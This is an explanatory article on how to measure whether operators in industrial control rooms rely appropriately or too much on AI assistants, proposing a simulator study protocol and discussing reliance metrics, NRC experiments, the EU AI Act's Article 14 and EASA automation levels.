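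Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance as following an assistant more often than it is right, so anyone who follows this assistant more than 70 per cent of the time overrelies. This is a poor standard for justified reliance, because people who cannot tell when an assistant is wrong should follow it every time if it is right more than half the time. Here, that gives them 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent if they follow it only 70 per cent of the time.

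Schoeffer and colleagues measure how well people choose when to follow an assistant by calculating where people's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at their level of adherence. In the 200 decisions, the operators' adherence was 89 per cent and the assistant's accuracy was 80 per cent, so the operators' final accuracy could have been from 69 to 91 per cent. It was 81 per cent, which gives a quality score of (81 − 69)/(91 − 69), or 0.55.

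This score should be compared with the score expected by chance. When adherence is above the assistant's accuracy, the score equals the share of overrides that were correct, here 12 of 22. People overriding at random would score 0.20 with this assistant, but 0.30 with one that is right 70 per cent of the time. Equal scores can therefore reflect different amounts of skill, although Schoeffer and colleagues recommend the score for comparing studies of different AI systems.

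In small studies, people can also appear to outperform an AI by luck. If the AI gives ten recommendations and seven are right, someone who follows seven at random has an 18 per cent chance of getting more answers right than the AI.

### Can anyone call an operator complacent?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on the website of the consultancy Aerossurance). They argue that researchers can't call an operator complacent unless they know how often she should have looked and can show that she looked less often.

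A missed signal isn't enough to prove complacency, because an operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once. Suppose the best schedule for the whole plant has her check the water pressure every ten minutes. Even if she follows the schedule perfectly, she will miss 60 per cent of the dips that last four minutes.

Many definitions of complacency already assume an optimal level of monitoring. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), for example, describe it as "sub-optimal monitoring" in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. One answer to Moray and Inagaki is to calculate that optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a flight simulation with one automated task by assigning costs to the ways participants could divide their attention.

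In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as complacent people would. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper. But practice could explain the improvement, since people may learn a task quickly and still check the automation too little.

The model also produced the same optimal schedule however reliable the automation was. That seems to conflict with the checking rule, under which a more reliable assistant justifies fewer checks. An optimum therefore depends on how researchers model the costs, so they should show whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable assumptions.

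Bahner and colleagues' verification score is an alternative that doesn't require a sampling rate. But it measures only whether a check was complete, and Moray and Inagaki could argue that a complete check isn't always worth the time. Researchers can use the checking rule to decide whether it is when they can estimate the rule's four quantities, as they can in a simulation where they control the errors and the costs.

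In a working plant, calling an operator complacent is easiest to defend when the conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. For example, if opening the pressure page costs 10 cents of her time and the other figures stay the same, opening it is worthwhile whenever more than one message in 4,000 is wrong. She would need very strong evidence of the assistant's reliability to justify never looking.

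### Is it acceptable to know less?

If an operator is right not to check some messages, she will sometimes know less about the plant than she would have without the assistant. That can be reasonable, because time she doesn't spend on the first reactor's cooling can go to the second reactor, where her attention may do more good. Shift supervisors delegate to human colleagues for the same reason, and they aren't expected to know every valve position.

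Complete awareness isn't a realistic alternative to relying on an assistant. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. Checking the assistant's output may also add little when the assistant is much better than the operator. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people who blindly follow such a system are likely to perform about as well as people who use explanations to evaluate its output.

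The case against delegation depends on who has to take over when the assistant fails. Berry and Czarnecki describe how the person responsible for a partly automated car can become too inattentive to take over when the car meets a situation it can't handle. They cite fatal accidents, and evidence from aviation and simulators that inattention grows with the level of automation. Performance while the automation works is therefore a poor guide to how much reliance is justified, because it leaves out what is lost when the automation fails.

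The reactor operator has seven minutes to decide whether to start the standby pump. If she needs ten minutes to work out what is happening, she can't act as the backup, even if it was sensible to save her attention on ordinary nights.

An assistant that only advises makes this harder, because the operator has to notice its error herself and has given up the knowledge she would need to do that. An alarm with its own thermometer gives some protection, but at 90 °C it may leave her very little time.

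Lower awareness therefore seems acceptable if someone or something else can take over in time, such as a colleague who is following the process or an automatic shutdown, or if the operator can rebuild her understanding before any harm occurs. If neither is true, she has to keep track of whatever she would need to know to take over, which in this plant means the water pressure, the reactor temperatures and the time left to act. She can let the assistant sort minor alarms and write the shift log.

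### Does the operator keep her own skill?

An operator who takes over must also be able to diagnose the fault, and that skill may fade if she always leaves diagnosis to the assistant. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes metrics to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that replaces them. It uses Qʜ for the person's performance alone, Qᴀ for the AI's alone and Qʜᴀ for their performance together.

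| Metric | Formula | In the 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (Qʜᴀ − the better of Qʜ and Qᴀ) / the better of Qʜ and Qᴀ | (81 − 80)/80 = 0.01 |
| Dependency Ratio | Qᴀ/Qʜᴀ | 80/81 = 0.99 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | 0.01 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | Change in Qʜ ÷ time between two tests | Needs a later test |

The Dependency Ratio is misleadingly named. If an operator corrected every error of an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.95. That would count as "AI-dominated" under Di Santi and Florida's guidelines, even though the operator judged every case correctly. When the AI is better than the person, the ratio also adds no information to the amplification index, because each can be calculated from the other.

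The drift rate, which is the change in an operator's unassisted performance over time, is more useful. Researchers measure it by periodically switching the assistant off and testing the operator alone. If she diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly in January and 64 per cent in July, her drift rate is −1 percentage point a month, even if her results with the assistant stayed the same or improved.

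Di Santi and Florida propose maximising joint performance, provided that the operator's unaided performance doesn't fall. This condition makes sense for diagnosing cooling faults, which the operator may have to do alone, but it is too strict for filling in the shift log. It also doesn't protect situation awareness, since an operator can remain excellent at diagnosing faults and still not know the current water pressure.

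Di Santi and Florida tested the metrics only in a computer simulation, with no human data. In the basic model, people and AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone, even when people lost no skill. The combination did better only after the researchers added a term that let human ability contribute to the joint result. The simulation shows that the metrics can separate patterns built into the model, but it can't show how quickly real operators lose skill or how much practice would prevent it.

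## How should a study be designed to tell support from overreliance?

To tell support from overreliance, researchers must compare how operators handle comparable faults without the assistant, with correct advice, with wrong advice, and after losing the assistant. Most of the experiments described so far left out at least one of these conditions, often the one without the assistant.

The study closest to a model design comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which uses simulators to study how new control-room designs affect operators. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 31 novices worked through a 45-step emergency procedure. At each step, the automation judged the state of the plant or suggested a setting, and the participant approved or rejected it. The automation was wrong on six steps. Two researchers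 played the rest of the crew from a script, and participants did two versions of the scenario in balanced order. But participants never did the procedure unaided and weren't asked questions about awareness, so the experiment can't show what the automation changed.

### The protocol

Suppose the chemical plant wants to test its assistant on a simulator. Researchers randomly divide the operators into two groups and give both the same 40 faults in three stages.

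| Stage | Faults | Assistant group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Unaided | Unaided |
| 2 | 20 | Assistant on: right 18 times, wrong twice | Unaided |
| 3 | 10 | Assistant off | Unaided |

At ten minutes a fault, this takes each operator nearly seven hours, spread over several sessions. A comparison group that never uses the assistant is worth including even though operators are scarce. People get better with practice, and without this group nobody could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the assistant. In stage 3, it also lets us compare operators who have lost the assistant with equally experienced operators who never had it.

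Faults can differ enormously in difficulty, as the hidden defects in the programming experiment did. Researchers can control for this by rotating which operators get wrong advice on each fault. With 60 operators in the assistant group, each of the 20 faults in stage 2 would come with wrong advice for six operators and right advice for the rest. The comparison group handles the same faults without the assistant.

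For every wrong recommendation, the displays need to include a reading that contradicts it, and the operator needs time to find that reading. Otherwise, following the advice isn't overreliance. Before the study starts, researchers should write down which reading it is, how long it takes to open and how long the operator has. They can then apply the checking rule to each case without knowing how it turned out.

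The simulated process should respond to what operators do. Watkins and colleagues removed the physics from their simulator so that every participant would have the same experience. This makes scenarios easy to match, but the reactor operator would no longer see the temperature keep rising after she opens the valve, and so would lose her second chance to doubt the diagnosis. In other control rooms, the consequences appear later and in other places. Mussi and colleagues point out that a local change to a busy railway timetable can affect traffic across the whole network, so a rail scenario has to keep running for some time after the decision.

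It is better to plant an error in a chat assistant by corrupting its data than by scripting a false message. If the message is scripted but the language model is free to answer questions, the operator may ask "are you sure?" and get the right answer. An assistant that receives last week's pressure reading will probably give a consistent diagnosis, forecast and reassurance, much as it would in a real failure. One of the two errors should be a false diagnosis and the other a missed fault, with half the operators getting each kind first.

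The software must also stay the same throughout the study. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for power grids that would keep learning from its operators' feedback. If a study used such an assistant, each operator would have a slightly different version by the last fault in stage 2. Researchers should switch the learning off or study it separately.

Operators should know that the assistant is usually right but sometimes wrong, which is roughly what Watkins and colleagues told their participants. They shouldn't know how many errors to expect or when.

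### What to record

The simulation freezes four times during stage 2. At each freeze, participants answer twelve questions, four for each level of awareness. Half the questions cover information that the assistant reported, and half cover information it did not. The comparison group gets the same freezes at the same moments.

On a wrong-advice fault, the simulation should stop as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the advice, and the questions should follow immediately, as in the spacecraft experiment that identified students who had looked without taking anything in. It should not stop earlier, because a question about water pressure might prompt her to check the pressure page. On a fault the assistant misses, it should stop when she reports the fault or when the deadline passes.

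The log records which pages she opened before deciding, whether they included the contradicting reading, and how long she took. Researchers then have to calculate reliance correctly, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. Watkins and colleagues define dependence on automation as the share of steps on which a participant followed its recommendation. But their formula for checking steps, in which participants verified an instrument or control, is

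(right evaluations accepted + wrong evaluations rejected)/17.

Two of the 17 evaluations were wrong. Someone who approved everything would score 15/17, or 88 per cent, while someone who caught both errors would score 100 per cent. The formula measures accuracy, so the average of about 94 per cent for these steps is weak evidence of how much participants depended on the automation.

Their measure for steps that required operating a control has a different problem. The automation carried out the action if the participant hadn't done so within ten seconds, but correct responses took about 24 seconds on average. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore have come from novices who were still looking for the valve. To avoid this problem, the plant's study should never count doing nothing as accepting.

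After each decision, but before learning the outcome, the operator rates her confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. She also rates her workload from 1 to 5 during some of the faults and fills in the NASA-TLX after each stage.

Finally, the study should include an event on the second reactor that the assistant doesn't cover. In a similar extra task in the nuclear experiment, participants had to tap any of twelve gauges that fell below 20 per cent. They caught only 58 per cent of the drops, yet rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. Low reported workload doesn't necessarily mean that operators are using their spare time to watch the rest of the plant.

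### Reading the results

The table compares the assistant group with the comparison group on the same faults.

| Performance with right advice | Awareness | Assistant's errors | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Kept | Handled as well as unaided | Support |
| Better | Lower | Missed more often than unaided | Overreliance |
| Better | Lower | Handled as well as unaided | Delegation whose risk is untested |
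| Better | Kept | Missed more often than unaided | Deference: operators had the facts but followed the assistant |
| No better, and workload is higher | Any | Any | Distraction |
| No better, and operators often reject right advice | Kept | Handled as well as unaided | Underreliance |

Calling the second row "overreliance" assumes that a check was worth the effort in those cases. The fourth row is also a form of overreliance, but it needs a different remedy. Another display of the water pressure won't help an operator who already knows the pressure but trusts the assistant's judgment over their own.

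Delegation is the hardest pattern to judge. The operators knew less about the plant, but this didn't hurt them in the cases the researchers happened to choose. Perhaps the planted errors were easy to spot, or an alarm sounded in time. Stage 3 is a harder test, because operators must then rely on the knowledge they have kept.

Researchers need to define what counts as keeping awareness before the study starts. The lack of a significant difference between the groups isn't enough to show that awareness was kept. Researchers can decide, for example, that a loss of ten percentage points would matter, and claim that awareness was kept only if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large. They should do this separately for each level of awareness.

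Measuring speed without workload can also make a change in automation look like an improvement when it may not be one. In another experiment, Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waited for approval with automation that went ahead unless the participant objected. Responses were faster with the second kind, but some measures suggested a higher workload, possibly because participants had to keep track of how long they had left to object.

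### A worked example

Suppose the plant's results are as follows (the numbers are invented). Unaided operators handle 70 per cent of faults in time. With the assistant, operators handle 92 per cent when the advice is right and 45 per cent when it is wrong. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong in normal use, the overall rate is

0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 45 = 89.65 per cent.

With the assistant, people perform almost 20 points better than they do unaided when its advice is right, and 25 points worse when it is wrong. A manager needs both figures to decide whether to buy the assistant or ban it.

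Out of 1,000 faults, the assistant lets operators handle 209 that they would otherwise have missed (22 per cent of 950). It also makes them miss 12 or 13 that they would otherwise have handled (25 per cent of 50). The plant is better off with the assistant unless an extra missed fault does, on average, about 17 times as much harm as handling an extra fault prevents. That could happen if the assistant tends to fail on unusual faults and those are the dangerous ones.

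Judged by average performance, the assistant would beat unaided work until 47 per cent of its advice was wrong. The average is also a poor guide to improvements. If a time stamp beside the pressure reading raised performance with wrong advice from 45 to 65 per cent, it would remove most of the harm, but the overall rate would rise by only one point, which few studies would detect. Researchers therefore have to test wrong-advice cases separately and combine them with the rest only at the end.

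Researchers can use the other measures to interpret the 25-point loss. If awareness of the next few minutes has fallen from 62 to 49 per cent and most of the misled operators never opened the pressure page, the results match the overreliance row. If the misled operators opened the page and could report the low pressure, the results match deference.

In stage 3, the assistant group handles 64 per cent of faults without help, down from 70 per cent in stage 1. The comparison group has improved to 74 per cent with practice, so the gap between the groups is ten points, more than the six-point drop. Some of that gap may close quickly once operators get used to working alone again, which researchers can check by comparing the first five faults of the stage with the last five.

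### Rare errors and first failures

At a realistic error rate of 5 per cent, 40 assisted faults would include only two cases where the assistant is wrong. An operator would need to work through 200 faults, which would take more than 33 hours, to see ten. The protocol's error rate of two in 20 is already a compromise between realism and including enough wrong cases.

An even higher error rate changes the behaviour under study, because operators who keep meeting errors learn to distrust the assistant. Participants in the spacecraft experiment seem to have done so after a single silent fault. The nuclear experiment had errors on 13 per cent of its steps, and each participant did two such scenarios. Watkins and colleagues found no general tendency towards complacency and suggest that participants may have distrusted an unfamiliar system. Twelve errors in one session could also have kept them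 alert.

Each operator can experience an assistant's first error only once, and changing the order of trials can't undo that experience. The first error should therefore come after at least ten correct recommendations, and researchers should report operators' responses to it separately from their responses to the second. Responses to the first error are the best available estimate of how operators behave when an assistant has worked well for months, though ten correct recommendations give them much less experience with the assistant than months of use would.

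This also limits the weighted average in the example. Performance on wrong advice measured at one error rate applies to another only if operators behave the same way at both, and they probably don't. Using only first failures makes that assumption more reasonable.

### How many operators, and how many freezes?

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance level, each group needs about

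n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

people, where the p's are the two success rates. For 70 and 45 per cent this gives 57. A study that counts only first failures should therefore have about 60 operators in each group, or 120 in all.

Few plants could recruit that many operators. If each operator met four cases in which the assistant was wrong instead of one, the study would need only about 23 operators per group, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person. But three of the four cases would come after the operator had reason to become suspicious.

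The number of freezes follows from a similar calculation. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in projection from 62 to 52 per cent, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. With 60 people per group, four freezes with four projection questions each are just enough. With 23 per group and the same four freezes, the smallest loss they could reliably detect is about 16 points. Tripling the freezes to twelve, the number Smith and colleagues used, would reduce this only to about 14 points. Four freezes are therefore sensible for most studies, because adding people improves detection far more than adding freezes.

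Watkins and colleagues report that their experiment, in which 31 people did both versions of the scenario, had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the versions. It had only a 38 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, such as one between trust and accuracy. Detecting that correlation reliably would take about 85 people. Because some data were lost, only 28 participants appear in the workload comparison, 19 in the heart-rate analysis and 14 in the main analysis of reaction times. A study that depends on sensors therefore needs to recruit many more people than its analyses require.

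### Students or licensed operators?

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, so the NRC's programme often uses students. It simplifies the panels and the procedure until the work is about as mentally demanding for a student as the real work is for an operator. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by comparing 71 students with 18 operators on the same type of touchscreen simulator. The groups didn't differ significantly in their NASA-TLX workload ratings, either overall or on any of the six scales, or in heart, brain or blood-oxygen measures.

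With only 18 operators, the comparison could easily have missed a difference smaller than about three quarters of a standard deviation. Operators also reported significantly lower demands than students on some scales of another questionnaire. In a third group, 30 operators used a conventional simulator with physical controls, and 12 of them rated their workload in the high range, compared with one of the 18 operators on touchscreens. The choice of simulator may therefore matter as much as the choice of participants, though the scenarios also differed.

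Similar workload doesn't imply similar reliance. Watkins and colleagues defend using students for procedures that don't require a deep understanding of the reactor, but say that results on trust still need testing with experienced operators. Overreliance on a diagnosis depends on that understanding, which studies with students leave out. A student who has never seen a pump fail has little basis for questioning the message about deposits, whereas a veteran may immediately know that deposits don't lower the pressure in a shared pipe. The mammography results suggest that expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it.

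A reasonable plan is to run the full protocol with trainees or engineering students, who can be recruited in large enough numbers, and then repeat stage 2 with as many licensed operators as the plant can spare. The smaller study can check whether operators are misled in the same kinds of cases, but not whether they are misled equally often.

### Order, time and tasks that invite reliance

Researchers usually deal with order effects by varying the order, but this is hard to do with real procedures. Watkins and colleagues balanced the order of their two scenarios but kept the steps within each one in sequence, as the emergency procedure requires. In the studies that Lin and colleagues compared, participants on the touchscreen simulator did the steps in blocks by type. The researchers varied the order of the blocks only partly, because in a real control room a checking step would never follow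 either of the other two types. The NRC devoted a separate volume in the series to the problem. For the plant's study, it is better to keep each fault realistic and vary the order of the faults.

Seven hours is also very short compared with a career. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) summarise several of their own studies. In one, overreliance grew as people kept using an AI that recommended decisions. The researchers had expected this in long, tiring sessions, but it also happened when people used the AI only briefly each time, over a longer period. A single-session study may therefore underestimate overreliance.

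One way to measure growth is to let everyone use the assistant for six weeks, with its first error coming in the first week for half the operators and in the sixth for the other half. Since nobody has seen the assistant fail before, any difference reflects time with it. With 30 people in each half, however, the comparison would reliably detect only a very large change, of about 36 percentage points.

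A difficult task can produce overreliance. Zhang and Reicherts report that in two of their studies, people often relied appropriately on AI recommendations in easy decisions but became much more overreliant in difficult ones. People who are very unsure of their own answer have little choice but to accept the AI's. Almost any assistant will therefore appear to cause overreliance if the plant tests only obscure faults, and almost none will if it tests only obvious ones. The study should include the full range of faults that operators meet, and researchers should report results separately for those that unaided operators usually handle and those they usually don't.

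The way the assistant presents its help can also affect overreliance. Professional pilots told Zhang and colleagues that they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. The researchers then tested an alternative for choosing a diversion airport. The system kept a table of nearby airports up to date and highlighted possible problems with each, without recommending one. Pilots overrelied less on these hints than on recommendations, and their decisions took about as long. They decided faster only when they had both hints and recommendations.

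The plant could therefore add a third group that uses the same AI in this form, with the reactor display highlighting the low pressure and rising temperature and leaving the diagnosis to the operator. If this group catches more errors, the presentation was at least partly responsible for the overreliance, and warning operators to be more careful would not address that cause. The errors have to be comparable, though. A system that still has last week's pressure reading won't highlight the pressure in either form.

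### When nothing can be frozen

Once the assistant is in use, researchers can't stop the plant or feed operators false advice. They also have fewer established methods. Of the 25 awareness measures whose setting Moens and colleagues could determine, researchers had used 21 in simulations but only 12 in real work.

A supervisor can still phone an operator during a shift, perhaps once or twice, to ask which way the water pressure is moving, and then compare the answer with the plant's log. When to ask depends on the work. According to Mussi and colleagues, air traffic supervisors make some decisions one or two hours ahead and others within minutes. A question does little harm during the first kind of decision but could be dangerous during the second. These questions will therefore miss the busiest moments, so good answers on a quiet night don't prove that an operator would be aware in an emergency.

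Logs can cover every shift. For each recommendation, the plant can record whether the operator opened a reading that could have contradicted it, how soon she accepted, and what the maintenance team later found. The maintenance findings matter most, because without them the plant knows only that the operator agreed and can't tell whether the recommendation was correct. Maintenance teams mostly investigate faults that caused trouble, so the plant should also pick some uneventful recommendations at random and have someone check thoroughly whether they were correct. If operators made an adequate check in all of 50 randomly chosen cases, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that they skip an adequate check less than about 6 per cent of the time.

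Near-miss reviews have the same selection problem as lists of accidents, but they are the best way to find out why something went wrong. A reviewer can ask what the displays showed, what the assistant reported, which data it used and what the operator believed at the time. At the reactor, these questions would soon reveal that nobody had connected the pressure gauge. The review should also include cases in which an operator caught an error, to learn which checks work.

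Neither method can show how crews would cope with a first failure or without the assistant. To test this, the plant needs regular simulator sessions in which crews handle a few faults without the assistant and occasionally face an error planted in its output. After the first session, operators will expect errors in the simulator, so they will probably do better there than in the control room. A fall in unaided performance from one session to the next is easier to interpret, because operators know both times that they are working without the assistant.

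A plant that is still installing the assistant can also introduce it to different crews at different times, in random order. Crews still waiting for it serve as the comparison group. The software can run in their control rooms with its output hidden, as it did in the simulated medical consultations, to show how often crews make the same mistakes without seeing its advice.

Workload ratings also need some caution. In a re-analysis of earlier experiments, the NRC found that both students and operators rated their workload lower than physiological signals indicated. Those signals are ambiguous too, but operators who report no strain may still be under strain.

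### What European law and aviation guidance ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. The article explicitly says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

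These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A plant first has to establish whether its assistant counts as high-risk.

Article 14 sets no limit on how often operators may follow wrong advice and prescribes no test. The results of stage 2 would be much better evidence that oversight works than a warning in the manual or an hour of training, which a provider might use to try to comply. An operator can know all about automation bias and still open the valve, just as trained physicians followed planted errors.

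In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, set out the levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Augments human abilities |
| 1B | Assists people in making decisions and selecting actions |
| 2A | Cooperates with people |
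| 2B | Collaborates with people |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts, but people can override it |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts, and people cannot override it |

The reactor assistant would be at level 1B. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues also held a workshop with 20 people developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. One question raised there was whether an AI needs to be a teammate at all or would work better as a tool. The researchers conclude that present levels of automation are not sufficient for effective teaming, so most testing will probably be needed at level 1 first.

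The most important test depends on the level. At 1B the operator makes every decision, so the main test is how she responds to wrong advice. At 3A the system has already acted, so researchers would need to measure how long she takes to notice a wrong action and whether she can still reverse it.
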